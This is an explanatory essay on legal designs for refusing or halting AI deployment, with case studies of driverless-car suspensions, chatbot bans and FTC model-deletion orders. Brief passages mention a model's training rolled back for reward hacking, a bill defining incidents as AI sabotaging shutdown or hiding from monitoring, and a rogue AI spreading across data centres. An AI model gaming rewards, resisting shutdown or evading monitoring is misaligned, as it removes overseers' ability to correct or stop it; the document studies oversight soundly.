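# Whether AI regulation can require the ability to refuse or halt deployment

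## What does it mean for a law to require a halt?

Most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is risk regulation, which requires a developer to assess what harm a system could do, reduce that harm, and keep records of both steps. A developer that has met these duties may normally go ahead. Some laws also let an authority refuse a system before release or order it off the market afterwards, or require the developer to keep a working means of switching it off. The subject became practical in June 2026, when a US government order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

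In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that "kill switch", the popular name for all such rules, is misleading, because stopping a system takes not only a device but also someone entitled to use it, evidence good enough to justify using it, and a rule about whose evidence counts. One of his examples is an accident in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them was entitled to press the escalator's marked stop button, but none did, and the man died ten days later.

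### Four legal designs

Under an approval requirement, release is unlawful until an authority, or an assessor it has authorised, agrees. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which takes US aircraft certification as its model, adds that the approval must be explicit and based on experiments that demonstrate safety. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof, and the authority can refuse because the case for safety is weak, even without evidence of danger. The process starts when the developer wants to release, so nothing has to go wrong first.

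A law that requires explicit consent keeps a product off the market until the authority approves it, whereas a law that only gives the authority a fixed time to object can let a product through if the authority does nothing. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A duty to file papers before release is weaker still, unless someone has the power to reject the filing. In China, for example, developers must file security self-assessments of their models with the Cyberspace Administration before deployment, according to the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*. Whether that amounts to approval depends on what the agency may do with the filing.

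A halt order applies to a system already in use. An authority orders the company to suspend, restrict or end the system's use, and it is up to the authority to justify the order. The system keeps running unless the authority acts, and the authority can act only after a trigger, such as an accident, a breach of the rules or a finding of imminent danger.

Laws differ widely in what they require of an authority before it can halt an activity. In US workplaces, an inspector cannot shut a plant down even when workers' lives are at immediate risk. Only a court can order the closure, at the Secretary of Labor's request. The US aviation regulator can order a halt itself, and in March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Perez, who compares these regimes, notes that the aircraft flew again only after operators had completed the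 corrections the regulator specified. A halt order can therefore come close to an approval requirement, in which the company must prove that the product is fit to return to use.

Under a duty to stop, the law sets a stopping condition in advance, and the developer, or the business using the system, must act when that condition arises, without waiting for an authority to decide. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, a business that deploys such a system must suspend it if the business has reason to think that using it according to the instructions may present a risk. Perez describes such triggers as self-judging, because the regulated firm decides whether the condition has been met. The burden of proof matters only if an authority later tries to show that the firm should have stopped; otherwise, the firm's judgement is final.

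More precise wording leaves less to judgement. For example, a California law on labelling AI-made content requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer add the label.

The duty to keep a shutdown capability requires the developer to maintain the technical means of stopping a system, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a company to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), end user access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Under such a duty, the developer decides only how to comply and must show that the means work. If the authority never checks them, a fault may go unnoticed until somebody needs to stop the system.

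### One design without another

Lawmakers can enact any of these designs alone. The European rules on high-risk systems provide for a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the person overseeing a system halt it in a safe state. Perez points out that no public authority may invoke it. In South Korea, by contrast, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function, so an official could lawfully demand a stop that the company has no means of performing.

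In practice, too, the authority to halt an AI system and the technical means to do so do not always exist together. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. In 632 incidents, he judged that a stop had been possible but absent. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and the other 126 lacked the technology. These totals call for some caution because two language models did the coding and agreed on feasibility in only 60 percent of incidents before he resolved their differences. A rule fixed in advance also assigned deepfakes and similar content to the legal group. Among agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, the numbers are small but suggestive: the technical means were missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in 5. A statute that creates an authority to order halts would do little in those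 30 cases.

Sometimes nobody knows where to send a halt order. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists, among its emergency measures, a way to find out which hardware a rogue AI system is running on. In the paper's hopeful case, the system has spread to only a few data centres that are easy to locate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for being able to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, and it accordingly defines an "Off Switch" as technical, legal and institutional infrastructure together. One can accept that definition without sharing the paper's view of the danger.

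The AI Kill Switch Act would combine two of the designs, a shutdown capability and a power for the Secretary of Homeland Security to order its use. A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as refused.

### Where a stop can fall

A developer can halt a model's training before it is finished. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back one model's training in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. After training, a developer can also restrict internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside its own organisation without releasing it. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical"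 threshold for cyber capability. It paused the internal activities that did not meet tighter security controls but continued development.

Outsiders gain access to a model when it is released. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had delayed the release of another model, GPT-5.6, because the US government asked it to. Perez, who gathers these cases, attributes that delay to voluntary agreements, and no authority ordered any of the three stops.

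After a model is released, a stop can end its use by everyone or by one customer. For example, a Chinese technical document on generative AI provides for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in one day. The word "suspend" in an AI law can therefore refer to either kind of stop. Perez excludes measures against single users from his count of stopping provisions because the system keeps running for everyone else.

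A law that applies only at release doesn't cover what happens before it. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave two reasons why a licence for deployment alone might not be enough. A model can be stolen before release, and a developer may never intend to release it broadly, instead using it privately to create intellectual property that the developer distributes by other means. Salvador would for that reason require authorisation before training as well as before deployment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider gates at training, weight release and API access.

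Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can cut off their access. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, copied and run by anyone, so its developer cannot shut down those copies.

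Product law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also reaches what users already have. Article 3 of the EU AI Act applies both terms to AI, and its definition of recall includes disabling the use of a system that deployers already have. A hosted model can be withdrawn or recalled in much the same way, by closing off access. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking down the file, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who had downloaded it. Because the Act defines both measures by their aim, a measure intended to recall a model legally counts as a recall even if it retrieves nothing.

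### A model two weeks after release

Suppose a company releases a hosted model on day 0. On day 14, security researchers show that users are getting it to find flaws in other people's software and write working attacks. The table shows what each design would permit on its own.

| Design | Day 0 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement | The authority can refuse release, or consent on conditions, if the company has not shown the model to be safe. | The authority can do nothing, unless the law also lets it revoke consent or enforce a condition. |
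| Halt order | The authority has no say, and the company releases when it likes. | The authority can order the company to cut off some or all users, if it can show that the legal trigger has occurred. |
| Duty to stop | The company must hold the model back if its own tests reveal a stopping condition. | The company must suspend the model if it concludes that the condition has arisen. An authority can challenge that conclusion later. |
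| Duty to keep a shutdown capability | The company may release the model once the means of stopping it work. | The company can cut off access, but nobody can make it do so. |

Approval on day 0 would not settle whether a model is still safe on day 14, because users keep finding ways around its safeguards after release. Salvador noted in 2024 that many new and effective attacks appeared every month. His scheme therefore attaches continuing safety duties to each approval.

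In the same example, a halt power can also fail because its trigger is too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a "covered incident". The definition includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. On day 14, a model that helps people attack software at their request might fit none of these, and the Secretary might have to wait for losses to grow. The company would have to be able to suspend the attackers' accounts, because that part of the bill covers users who pose a risk of breaking the law, but the Secretary would not yet have the power to order it to do so.

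If the company had instead published the weights on day 0, a halt order on day 14 could shut down the download page and the company's own service. Every copy already downloaded would keep running, so only a refusal before release would be fully effective for such a model.

Whether AI regulation can require the ability to refuse or halt deployment is thus three questions. The first is whether law can contain such powers at all, or whether the logic of risk regulation or the limits that courts place on government rule them out. The second is whether existing law contains them. Perez found binding stopping provisions in seven of forty AI instruments, only three of which provide a way to stop a system in operation. He left out laws on older activities, such as driving, that now involve AI. The third is whether the powers would work, which depends on whether the authority would learn of the danger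 in time and whether the recipient of its order could carry it out.

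## Does treating AI as a risk to be managed rule out saying no?

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that risk regulation usually tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and rarely asks whether they should use it at all. But she counts bans, licences and recalls among the tools of risk regulation, so on her account a legislature that wants the power to refuse a deployment does not need a different kind of law. Her complaint is that lawmakers dealing with AI have mostly chosen impact assessments over these tools.

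Kaminski examined five texts. The two European ones were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The American ones were a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and a Washington State bill on automated decisions by public agencies. None set up a true licensing system. The draft AI Act came closest for companies, because outside bodies would inspect AI that affected the safety of products. The Washington bill required a state official to approve each agency's assessment. Otherwise the texts relied heavily on organisations to assess and reduce risks themselves, which Kaminski calls risk regulation "lite".

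The five texts also set out more procedures than substantive requirements. NIST let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and the draft AI Act left much of its technical content to private standards bodies. Only the GDPR and the Washington bill gave people a right to contest a decision made about them. Kaminski thinks the weakness of individual claims matters for prevention as well as fairness, because lawsuits give companies a reason to take mitigation seriously and, over time, the judgments help regulators set standards.

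### Older models and their problems

Kaminski traces these laws to four older models of risk regulation, which differ in who could stop a project.

| Model | How it works | Who could stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment, from US agencies of the 1960s to 1980s | An agency measures a harm and usually weighs the cost of reducing it against the benefit. | The agency, if the measured harm is large enough |
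| Democratic oversight, from the US National Environmental Policy Act | The body behind a project publishes an assessment before work starts, and the public comments. | Nobody, under the assessment procedure alone |
| Risk-based allocation, from Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 | A regulator scores firms or activities by risk and concentrates its inspections on the highest scores. | The regulator, if the law also gives it that power |
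| Enterprise risk management, from business practice | A company looks for its own risks and reduces them in a continuing cycle. | The company's management |

AI laws mostly follow risk-based allocation or enterprise risk management, so Kaminski expects much of what companies learn from their assessments to stay inside the company.

Her term "policy baggage" refers to the problems that a legal tool brings with it from the fields where it began. Two of these are that regulators handle measurable harms better than others and that numbers can hide policy choices. When US regulators set safe levels for suspected carcinogens in food, they converted the results of animal studies with a factor of one hundred, which was more a judgement about caution than a scientific finding. The problem is harder for AI developers because the draft AI Act called for testing against "probabilistic thresholds" even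 when the harm was to a person's dignity or privacy.

Two medical examples illustrate the preference for repair. One American algorithm, which helped to allocate extra care, used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers who found this proposed a better measure and did not suggest that hospitals stop using the algorithm. NarxCare, the other example, searches prescription databases for signs of opioid abuse and often flags cancer patients, who see several specialists, as people shopping for drugs. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva found no scientific indication that such monitoring reduces overdose deaths, but Kaminski writes that few people have seriously called for an end to it. Repair may well have been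 the right answer for the first algorithm, which could do good once it measured need. The case for asking whether to use the system at all is much stronger for NarxCare.

### The argument step by step

Kaminski does not set her argument out formally, but it can be rebuilt as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen to regulate AI as a source of risk.
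2. Within risk regulation, they have relied on assessment and mitigation and made little use of bans, licences and measures after release.
3. Assessment and mitigation begin with a system that somebody intends to use, and look for ways to make it acceptable.
4. Assessments give too little weight to harms that are hard to measure, so the case against a system looks weaker than it is.
5. The developer usually makes the assessment and decides how much risk is acceptable.
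6. Therefore, AI regulation tends to lead to use with mitigation and seldom to a refusal.

The first two premises are claims about what lawmakers have done, and the article's evidence for them is fairly thin. Kaminski chose her five texts for their influence and variety, and two were bills that no legislature had passed. But Perez's later and larger count of stopping provisions also supports the premises. Exceptions include the AI Act itself, which bans some practices outright and requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems be acceptable.

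The third premise determines whether a refusal is impossible or merely rare. Kaminski put it more strongly in *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short Lawfare summary of her article, where she wrote that choosing risk regulation "entails" choosing to develop and use AI in the first place. In the article itself, she mostly wrote "typically" and "often".

Treating AI as a risk to be managed does not logically rule out saying no. A regulator can estimate the risk that remains after the developer has applied every safeguard it can, and refuse the system if that risk exceeds the most the rule tolerates. Drug regulators turn products down in roughly this way, by weighing risks against benefits. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, also lists not starting or continuing the activity that causes a risk as one way to treat it. Risk management rules out refusal only if the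 limit is so high that no system exceeds it, or if the rule requires no action when one does.

Those two conditions are institutional, because they depend on who sets T, who measures R, and whether anyone has a duty to act on the result.

### Stopping in the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a good test of Kaminski's argument because it follows enterprise risk management, the model that gives outsiders the least say. Even so, NIST writes that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, the organisation should safely stop developing and deploying it until the risks are adequately controlled. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risks. The passage does not let a developer offset these against the system's benefits, although "until" implies that the stop is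 temporary.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the detailed part of the framework, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. After studying the setting in which a system will operate, the organisation should be able to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation should determine whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Manage 1.3 lists avoiding a risk as a possible response, alongside mitigating, transferring and accepting it. Under Manage 2.1, the organisation should consider workable alternatives without AI.

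For systems already in use, Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is "inconsistent with intended use". That condition is narrow, because a system can do what its owner intended and still cause harm. The accompanying advice in NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of its online Playbook, is broader, saying that deactivation may be necessary when, for example, risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or its capacity to mitigate them adequately. The same chapter warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, a consideration Kaminski finds missing from risk regulation.

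The third premise is therefore wrong about this framework, which repeatedly mentions the possibility of not proceeding. The fifth premise is right, and Kaminski's argument depends mostly on it. The framework is voluntary, and NIST lets organisations select the items they want, so a company could adopt it and leave out Manage 1.1. NIST also prescribes no risk tolerance. Where no law or industry rule sets one, the organisation defines its own, so a company whose product exceeds its own limit can raise that limit.

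Nobody in particular has to ask whether the system is needed, either, because NIST makes that question the "joint responsibility of all AI actors", a group that includes the organisations that build, test and deploy the system. Each can reasonably assume that another has dealt with the question. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives. It is now revising the document.

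A legislature could turn the same procedure into a power to refuse. It would have to set T in law, have someone other than the developer measure R, and forbid release whenever R exceeded T. Kaminski wants to keep risk regulation, partly because the alternatives fit AI poorly. People harmed by an AI system often cannot prove what caused the harm, and a lawsuit comes too late to prevent it. She considers several tools underused, including required kill switches, thresholds at which a system must shut down, and conditional licences, which would let a regulator end any use that broke the conditions.

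### A one-in-10,000 catastrophe

An authority with the power to refuse still needs a rule for when to use it, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions. The choice of rule matters most for rare disasters. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), who wrote guidance on catastrophic risks to accompany NIST's framework, warn that some AI systems could pose a risk of catastrophe for society as a whole.

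Suppose that a new model would prevent 50 deaths a year by improving medical diagnosis, but that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. These figures are invented.

An expected-harm test multiplies the probability by the number of deaths:

1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

Because the model would prevent 50 deaths a year, it passes the test with an expected net gain of 40 lives a year. A fixed ceiling depends only on the probability of catastrophe. If the law refuses any model with more than a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophe, this one would be refused because its risk is a hundred times the limit. Both rules are forms of risk regulation, and both authorities have used the same estimates.

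Changing one assumption at a time shows what decides the result:

| Change | Expected-harm test | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve (10 deaths expected, 50 prevented) | Refuse |
| Ordinary software could prevent 45 of the 50 deaths | Refuse (10 expected, 5 more prevented) | Refuse |
| The catastrophe would kill 1 million people | Refuse (100 expected, 50 prevented) | Refuse |
| The annual probability is 1 in 2 million | Approve (0.05 expected, 50 prevented) | Approve |
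| The ceiling is 1 in 1,000 | Approve (10 expected, 50 prevented) | Approve |

Under the expected-harm test, the authority would refuse the model if the catastrophe were large enough, or if it compared the model with the best alternative instead of with nothing. Following NIST's advice to consider alternatives without AI could therefore reverse a decision. The ceiling doesn't count benefits, so the authority would have to refuse this model even if it prevented 10,000 deaths a year.

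In practice, nobody would know the probability as precisely as in the example. One expert might put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and the authority might trust them equally. An official who takes the midpoint in orders of magnitude gets 1 in 10,000 and approves the model. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives about 1 in 2,000, or 50.5 expected deaths a year, and the official narrowly refuses it. Averaging is the correct method for an expected-harm test, and the more pessimistic estimate accounts for almost all of the total. An assessment that reports only a middle estimate can therefore make a dangerous system look acceptable.

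The risk of a catastrophe also grows with the number of models. If a hundred developers each release such a model and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 9.5 percent. All hundred models would still pass the expected-harm test, both individually and together, because together they would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and cause an expected 1,000. Anyone who would still refuse must believe that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, perhaps because society might not recover from it. With the one-in-a-million ceiling, the ten-year chance for a hundred models would be at most about 0.1 percent.

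NIST does not choose between the two rules. It defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, which suits an expected-harm test. It also advises stopping when catastrophic risks are present, which is closer to a ceiling, but it gives no figure for one.

### Who should have to prove what?

The fourth premise, about harms that are hard to measure, is true only of some laws, depending on who bears the burden of proof. A harm that nobody can measure will not stop a system's release if an authority must prove that the system is dangerous, but it can keep the system off the market if the developer must prove that it is safe. NIST states that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. It asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, but documentation alone does not change the outcome.

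American law has placed the burden of proof differently at different times. The Delaney Clause of 1958 took a zero-tolerance approach to any food additive that research showed might cause cancer. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before it could demand tests, according to the legal historian William Boyd, whose account Kaminski follows. An AI regulator that had to prove danger before it could examine a model would have the same problem, because the developer holds most of the information the regulator would need for that proof.

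Defenders of earlier action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has no agreed definition. Kaminski describes a weaker version, which lets governments act before anyone has proved cause and effect, and a stronger one, which requires them to regulate until it is clear that there is no danger of serious harm. Taken literally, the stronger version would block almost any general-purpose technology, because nobody can prove that one will never cause serious harm.

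In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its developer shows that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes are legitimate. Kaminski describes the result as self-assessment and certification combined with what is in effect licensing. Unlike the NIST framework, the proposal would require the developer to explain what the system is for, and would keep the system off the market if the explanation failed.

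The main difficulty is that people disagree about what terms such as "unfair" mean. Some think fairness means treating everyone alike, while others think it requires making up for existing disadvantage. A licensing authority would have to choose between these views or approve whatever paperwork it received. But somebody makes that choice under any system. If the law leaves it to developers, they decide privately and have a stake in the outcome, whereas an authority can be required to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

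Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would generally let people experiment with new technologies and deal with problems if they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Refusals also harm people. In the example above, the ceiling leads to an expected 40 additional deaths a year, and the patients who die will probably never learn that a model could have helped them. A policy built around worst cases would cause such losses repeatedly, mostly to prevent catastrophes that would never have happened.

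The best reply is that correcting problems later works only if the harm is small enough to repair and can be traced to its cause. Kaminski gives reasons to doubt that AI harms meet these conditions: outsiders often cannot see how a system reached its result, its makers may not have been able to foresee the harm, and litigation requires expensive technical expertise. Developers also cannot take back an open-weight model after release. Thierer's exception for serious harm leaves room for some refusals, so he disagrees with Malgieri and Pasquale mainly about who should bear the burden of proof, and for how many systems.

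The economist Bronwyn Howell, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in 2024, objects to precaution on different grounds. She draws on an old distinction in economics between risk, where people can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. She thinks generative AI mostly involves uncertainty, so rules that depend on identifying and managing harms in advance cannot do all they are meant to do. This is a serious objection to the arithmetic above, because a regulator might have no sound basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

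Uncertainty is a weaker argument for release, since it undermines a developer's assurance of safety as much as a regulator's forecast of harm. Kaminski, drawing on the legal scholar Daniel Farber, notes that failures in complex systems tend to include many tiny events and a few enormous ones. A model's first year without a disaster is therefore poor evidence about its worst case. Waiting for better science also has drawbacks. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner found a strong correlation between laws directing US agencies to base decisions on science and those agencies' failure to act, under administrations of every political persuasion.

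How much evidence the authority needs could also depend on what it wants to do. If a regulator wrongly suspends a hosted model for a week, users lose a week's service. A permanent refusal does much more harm if it is wrong, so it should need a stronger case. Conditional licensing uses this difference by letting the authority allow a limited release, widen it as evidence accumulates, and end it if the developer breaks the conditions. Open weights do not allow this gradual approach, so the authority would have to decide before the first download how much uncertainty to accept.

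## Where do regulators already refuse or stop AI products?

California already licenses driverless cars in this conditional way. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run them on public roads, and the DMV can later narrow or suspend it. Other regulators have stopped chatbots, facial recognition and the training of models, mostly under laws written without AI in mind. Powers to stop AI are therefore more common than Perez's count of AI instruments suggests.

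### Driverless cars

California's current rules date from April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it applies for commercial deployment. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. The DMV can refuse a permit if it determines that the cars would pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Permits don't expire, but the DMV can suspend or revoke them.

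The DMV could already suspend permits under its earlier rules, and in 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists four grounds, including unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. According to the suspension order, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department received the rest only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. If the DMV was right, it lacked the full video for the first 11 of the 22 days between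 the crash and the suspension.

The suspension had no fixed length. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back and let it keep testing with safety drivers. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country and recalled all 950 of them for a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had begun investigating on 16 October and closed the case after the recall. A year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report it fully (Fortune, 2024). GM (2024) then announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money the work would need. Cruise never completed the steps to get its permits back. A later California State Assembly paper describes it as having lost both, though legally the DMV had only suspended them.

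Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, first limited its service without a regulator's order. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day an internal safety committee restricted freeway driving. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

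The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to company recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one incident on 5 November, three cars drove into a closure near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

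On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It had found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The April rules let the department act without the usual 30 days' notice on grounds that include an imminent hazard. The company may request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

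The order barring Waymo from California freeways left it free to carry passengers on city streets. Under the April rules, the DMV can restrict a permit by road type, area, weather, hours or fleet size, so it no longer has to choose between doing nothing and stopping a whole service. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The DMV has given no date for Waymo's return to California freeways. Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

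Eight days after the order, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns how the cars respond to officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed. The second concerns closed lanes. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways instead. California's rules also allow the DMV to immediately suspend any vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving system, so the department could probably stop the entire fleet.

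Waymo's history gives regulators a reason to test a repair before they let a product return. The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies, and the company uses its own data to show that it has. NHTSA is now asking whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

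California also requires a shutdown capability. Since July 2026, companies that deploy most kinds of fully driverless car have had to certify that remote staff can immobilise a vehicle. They must also certify that they will direct their fleet out of an area within two minutes of an electronic message from an emergency official. Firefighters can therefore clear the cars from a street without waiting for the DMV to find a hazard.

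### Chatbots and personal data

Almost every AI service handles personal data, which gives data protection authorities a wide reach. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. The authority has to identify a problem with the data but need not show that the product is dangerous. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so banning it from processing Italians' data, for example, effectively stops it from serving Italy.

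Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It acted under an urgent procedure before finishing its investigation, and OpenAI cut off Italian users the next day. The Garante then published a list of conditions. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and a step in which users confirmed their age.

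The same power worked less well against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the website reportedly remained reachable. OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted to keep its Italian users, and a company that denies operating in Italy has much less reason to do so.

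On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' public posts. It suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy, in effect since 26 June, that allowed the training, and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. This was a preventive measure, which the authority may impose before deciding whether a company has broken the law. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object, but it kept the bar on using the data of people under 18.

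This kind of order depends on whose data the developer uses. If Meta had trained the same model only on data it was entitled to use, the Brazilian authority would have had no grounds to intervene, however dangerous the model was.

### Deleted models and a banned use

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. AI companies hold no FTC permit that it could suspend, so it normally has to negotiate a settlement or win a case, which takes years. But it can require a company to destroy a model, which goes further than a suspension.

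In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. Everalbum had shut the app down the year before.

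Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC's complaint described thousands of false matches, after which employees followed customers, searched them or publicly accused them. In December 2023 the company agreed to an FTC order that banned it from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. Rite Aid had stopped using the system about three years earlier, so the order prevented it from using the system again but did nothing for the customers staff had wrongly accused. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

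New commissioners can also undo an FTC order. In 2024 the agency barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set that order aside, concluding that the complaint did not show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

### Medical devices

Companies may not sell most medical AI in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. A company normally has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, so an approval requirement can coexist with a large industry.

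A device with no equivalent needs its own evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and 90 percent of those who did not. The FDA could judge whether these figures were good enough because it knew what the device was for, who would use it, and what would happen after a positive result.

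Software changes after approval, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The company can make the updates described in the plan without a new application. It still needs a new application for other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The weakness of the equivalence route is that it compares a new device with an older one, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older one. The FDA's authority also depends on a product's intended use. Software sold to diagnose cancer is a medical device, but a general chatbot usually is not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

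### The kill function in financial trading

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. European law now requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, Article 12). "Kill functionality" is the regulation's term for this ability.

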